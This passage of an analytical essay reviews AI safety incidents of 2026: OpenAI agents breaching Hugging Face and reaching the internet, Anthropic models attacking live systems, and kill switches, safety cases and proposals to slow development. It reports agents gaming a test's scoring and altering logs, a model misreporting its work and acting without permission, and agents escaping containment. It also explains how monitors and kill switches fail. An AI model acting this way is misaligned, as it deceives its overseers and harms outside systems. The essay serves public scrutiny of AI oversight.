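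Three in 141,006 is a low rate, about one in 47,000, but a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests should expect such failures several times a year. The true rate may be higher, because the count includes only the breaches that Anthropic's search found. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might have searched much later, and the lag in the table would have been longer. OpenAI's report led Anthropic to find failures that neither Anthropic nor most of the victims had noticed, which is a strong argument for publishing incidents.

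### Pauses and a shelved release

Immediately after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused all research in which its frontier models could run code or use tools to reach the internet. It later stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and put its largest planned run on hold. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well.) OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring hadn't covered every test and training run in which models used tools.

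It also introduced a rule that staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm. About a month later, on 20 September, the monitor caught the model that had reached the chatbot, and a staff member acknowledged the alert. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and that staff were then unsure whether it was supposed to. Somebody shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, which was five times as long as the rule allowed if the alert was one of the most serious kind.

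OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. In November it announced a central system, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*, that can stop any research job within 35 seconds. A job needs permission from Control Room each time it requests output from a model, so stopping the job doesn't depend on it obeying an order. If Control Room fails, all jobs lose permission.

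The 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the order. Most of the delay in September came earlier, while people worked out what to do. The new system will therefore help most where the monitor can give the order itself, which The Insider says it can now do. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed independent test results, how often anyone has used the system, or how many stops were false alarms. The number of false alarms matters because staff who see too many may start to override the monitor.

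The staged protections OpenAI published in November build on this. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that work now stops automatically if the monitor detects that a model in training has reached the internet. Once employees start using a model, they can give it access to the wider internet, company messages and code. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI relies more on alignment and live monitoring at that stage. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that monitoring now covers all internal uses with tools, which closes the gap OpenAI admitted in August.

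OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to the Astra model it released in September. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems discussed the model. In tests, it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI still hopes to train later models from the same base.

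OpenAI made this correction before any customer was harmed, and gave up a product to do so. But Sam Altman, its chief executive, described the decision as normal, saying the model wouldn't have been good for users. A model that lies about its work is both dangerous and a bad product, so OpenAI's commercial interest and its safety rules favored the same decision. The decision is weaker evidence of what the company would do if its safety staff considered a popular model dangerous.

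### What a safety case must show

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally full safety cases, before continuing reinforcement learning on any frontier model. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a system counts as unsafe until somebody makes a convincing argument that it is safe enough, so a list of completed tests isn't a safety case. In a safety case, the developer has to state the objective, argue that the system meets it, support each step with evidence, and specify the conditions under which the argument holds.

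Suppose OpenAI had written a safety case for its July hacking tests. The objective might have been that no agent would affect a computer outside the company. The argument would have been that the agents couldn't get out of their environment and that a monitor would stop any that did. For evidence, OpenAI could have hired skilled attackers to try to get out, and checked how quickly the monitor caught them. The conditions would have specified which models the argument covered. The sighting of 26 May would have refuted the claim that agents couldn't get out, and the tests would have had to stop until OpenAI had a better argument. But the safety case would have helped only if the team that saw the agents had told whoever was responsible for it.

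Buhl and colleagues sketch a possible objective for a released model, which is to keep its chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million a year. No record of safe operation could establish this. As a rule of thumb, *n* years without an event give 95% confidence only that the yearly chance is below about 3/*n*, so reaching one in ten million would take about 30 million years. Most of the support therefore has to come from understanding why the system is safe.

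The easiest safety case to make is that a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but this gets harder to argue as models improve. A developer then has to argue that its safeguards would hold, or that the model wouldn't use its abilities to do serious harm. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to show reliably that more dangerous systems are safe. Critics of safety cases in other industries say they can create false confidence, because good ones are hard to write and review. There is little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, though most practitioners think they work.

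OpenAI says it is working towards full safety cases. Its guidelines, as Mowshowitz summarises them, include asking colleagues to write down how a training run might go wrong, and getting approval from OpenAI's research lead, head of safety and chief scientist. Mowshowitz would add the board and some of the technical staff to the list of approvers. He also wants an attempted violation to count as an incident even if a safeguard prevents it, which would give OpenAI the kind of near-miss reports that aviation learned from.

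According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), by November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. Only six weeks earlier, it had described safety cases as an aspiration. A large laboratory runs many such jobs, so most of these safety cases are probably much less detailed than the ones Buhl and colleagues have in mind.

### Whether the signals can be trusted

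Monitors and safety cases both depend on evidence about how a model behaves, but the expert review led by Bengio found that models increasingly recognise tests. The usual worry is that a model will behave well in a test and badly afterwards.

Anthropic's breaches revealed the opposite problem. CyberScoop reports that the three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems were live and carried on attacking. Mythos 5 also noticed the signs but concluded that it must still be in a simulation, partly because the computer's clock gave the year as 2026. The newest of the three, an unreleased model, concluded that the target was real and stopped.

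The newest model's restraint is encouraging, but it is only one case. Improving the tests will not easily prevent mistakes like Mythos 5's. Developers make tests more realistic so that models can't tell them from ordinary work, but a model that has seen many realistic tests has more reason to suspect that ordinary work is a test. It would be safer to aim for a model that behaves the same way whatever it believes about its surroundings, but nobody can confirm that a model does this without knowing what it believes.

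Developers now rely heavily on the reasoning that models write out as they work, which can be very informative. In a passage quoted in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, one agent in the July incident concludes that another is doing something malicious and declines to take part. OpenAI's guidelines say not to train models on this written reasoning, presumably because a model punished for expressing a bad intention may learn to leave it out and act on it anyway.

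Even without such training, the reasoning may become less useful. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI wants the first shared limit on AI development to depend on how well developers can monitor their models, because models' behaviour gets harder to track as they become more capable. If OpenAI is right, the safeguard that caught the September escape will work less well on more capable models, where it is needed more.

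Agents may also tamper with the evidence. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the outside investigation into the July incident, about 1,200 agents took part in the messaging. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on every task in the test, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the results. Some tried to alter logs. Investigators could reconstruct what happened, but they would be unwise to count on doing so with more capable agents unless the logs are out of the agents' reach.

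### Who investigated

OpenAI let outsiders investigate, which few companies have done. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

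But OpenAI decided which days the outsiders would examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. That covers the attack but not the warnings in May, June and early July, or the week OpenAI took to connect the attack with its own models. The outsiders could therefore explain what the agents did much better than why OpenAI responded slowly, for which the public has only the company's account.

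METR has since asked for more. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators need to be able to run the models involved and reproduce the behaviour, see complete records, interview staff, and search the training data for similar episodes. One commenter on the investigation wanted access and editorial independence like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, imposed by law if companies won't grant them. The comparison is apt because airlines don't choose which parts of a flight the board may examine.

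### Two readings of the year

On a favourable reading, AI safety was managed successfully in 2026. The errors killed no one, the companies disclosed them, and safeguards became stricter each time. OpenAI took eight days to notice the breach in July, but in September it caught an escape as it happened. One company shelved a model and another delayed its next one without waiting for a disaster.

On an unfavourable reading, the companies changed their safeguards after the old ones had failed, then assessed the new ones themselves. OpenAI had three warnings before the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic looked for breaches only after a competitor had admitted to one. The new procedure for stopping a dangerous run failed the first time it is known to have been needed.

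The unfavourable reading goes too far if it means that companies act only after a failure, because the shelved release and Anthropic's delay are counterexamples. The other half of the reading is well supported, because OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when their safeguards were good enough to resume, and no regulator had to agree.

The favourable reading relies too much on the fact that the agents did little damage. They had internet access for more than a week before OpenAI contained them. The damage was small mainly because they were trying to get the answers to a test, and OpenAI (2026) says all the evidence suggests that they were fixated on that. The response would have been just as slow if they had been pursuing something worse. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks that a more capable group of agents with a similar degree of misalignment could have done catastrophic damage. One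 of the outside investigators writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning and might be the last one.

These cases are also too few to show a trend. The September escape was less serious than the July breach and happened during a training run, where monitoring was strongest, so the circumstances may explain the faster response as much as anything OpenAI had learned. Nobody can calculate the lag for an incident that nobody has noticed, and such incidents may have the longest lags. Companies that have disclosed nothing may have better containment, or they may not have done a search on the scale of 141,006 test runs. The disclosed cases show that these failures can happen at leading companies, but not how often they happen or whether they are becoming rarer.

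### The case for slowing down

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow the growth of AI capabilities until safety work can keep up. His reasons are that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face incident in July could have happened to any of the leading companies.

He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so researchers would have had little to study. Today's models do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He believes a slowdown that gained even a year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, if people used that time to improve alignment. Gan's model of a slowdown also depends on how people use the time.

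In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei rejects stopping altogether. He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Amodei also says that Anthropic voluntarily delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, for its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, is moving more than 100 others, and has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期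 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that the company will wait longer if its safeguards aren't ready in January.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research meant to make later models more capable. During the wait, it can still use the model for safety and security work once it has cleared the model for internal use. Amodei wants a law requiring a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

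If a company produces a new generation of models every 120 days and each generation has to help build the next, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 12%, a 60-day wait by at most 50%, and a 90-day wait by at most 75%. The real effect would be smaller because people and older models would keep working during the wait. The wait would matter more if AI made the rest of the cycle very short. However fast the models worked, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, a 60-day wait about six, and a 14-day wait about 26.

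The period also has to be long enough for people to learn something. OpenAI took 55 days to go from first seeing its agents' messages to containing them. A company that studied a new model closely for 14 days might do better, but it could still miss what OpenAI's staff misunderstood for nearly eight weeks. The exemption for safety work could weaken the rule further, because much research on making models reliable also makes them more useful.

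Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit, thinks even the proposed legal periods are too short. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". He is partly right, because the periods would still allow four to six generations a year, which is very fast. But a limit that holds would be better than a new generation every few weeks.

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents Anthropic's own measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. He agrees that voluntary restraint isn't enough, because one company that ignores the rules could endanger everyone. Besides the waiting period, he wants laws that require risk assessments before training, outside tests and audits, and employee-like access for evaluators, and that let regulators block models whose safeguards haven't kept pace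 with their abilities.

On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar proposal. They called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, which developers could exceed only with adequate safeguards. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that they cited the cost of the September pause as a reason for common standards, so that a cautious company doesn't fall behind.

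They suggest measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that gives each correct next word a one in ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives it a one in five chance has a perplexity of 5, so lower is better. Scores would be simple to compare if everyone used the same text and method. But perplexity could miss what a model gains from later training or from reasoning for longer, much as the computing thresholds in the law do. The other tests that OpenAI wants to use alongside it would have to measure those gains.

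A joint body might eventually set such standards. Mowshowitz reported in September that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to form one by early 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It didn't seem to have started work by early December. Amodei notes that some agreements to slow down would be legally difficult without government support, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to. If the body does start, its value will depend on whether it can examine its founders and say no to them.

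### Whether slowing is enough

Mowshowitz supports most of Amodei's proposals but disputes the belief behind them. According to his response to the second essay, Amodei believes that careful operation and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Mowshowitz accepts that this mostly works for today's models, but he sees no explanation of why Anthropic thinks it can build much more capable AI safely, or how it would find out in time that it couldn't. Amodei's promise to stop is useful only if Anthropic can find that out in time.

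The events of 2026 give Mowshowitz some support. OpenAI's failures in June and July were mostly operational failures that better procedures could have prevented. That is good news for now, but it doesn't show whether any procedure would contain a system that understands its overseers better than they understand it. This is the untested step in the first-attempt argument.

He also doubts that the proposed rules would have much force. A company that wanted to mislead the public could write a risk report that satisfied the law and revealed little. He says the promise to give evaluators the same access as an employee has been weakened because companies have trade secrets to protect. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause by every country. This is a fair question, because the fear that authoritarian states will build powerful AI first is an objection only to pausing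 without them.

Charlie Bullock, of the legal research organisation LawAI, agrees with much of the essay but distrusts Anthropic, its author's company. According to Common Dreams, he says the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft in October. The draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Bullock proposes to write the bill the essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

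Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, object to any law that judges models one at a time. They argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so approval would let companies carry on as before with the government's endorsement. The undetected breaches at Anthropic make this plausible. The objection is weaker against rules that apply to every frontier model, such as the waiting period, because those don't require anyone to identify the dangerous ones.

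Others would set a stricter condition for continuing. Mowshowitz quotes Sean Heelan, who complains that OpenAI assumes its training must go on and tries to minimize incidents. Heelan thinks a company should first be able to guarantee that it won't interfere with anyone else's systems. Mowshowitz would tolerate some interference if the company could easily pay for the damage and did. The Hugging Face breach might meet that test, but an accident of the size Amodei fears, costing hundreds of billions of dollars, would not.

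Florida's attorney general has asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until outsiders approve its safeguards. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would go further. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until federal rules are in place.

If some errors can't be corrected, a ban has an important advantage over the other proposals, because it doesn't depend on noticing and repairing errors afterwards. But somebody would still have to decide which systems it covers. AI already outperforms most people at some intellectual tasks and does poorly at others, so an inspector couldn't easily check whether a system "surpasses human abilities". If Westover and Sheffield are right about how poorly people can judge a model's dangers, the limit would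 have to be well below the level anyone fears, and the country would give up some safe and useful systems.

The temporary pause in the bill would be easier to enforce, since stopping all advanced training wouldn't require ranking models by danger. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September is evidence that a company can stop its most important work at short notice and restart it, but it is poor evidence about a pause of several years, during which rivals abroad would keep working unless their governments had also agreed to stop.
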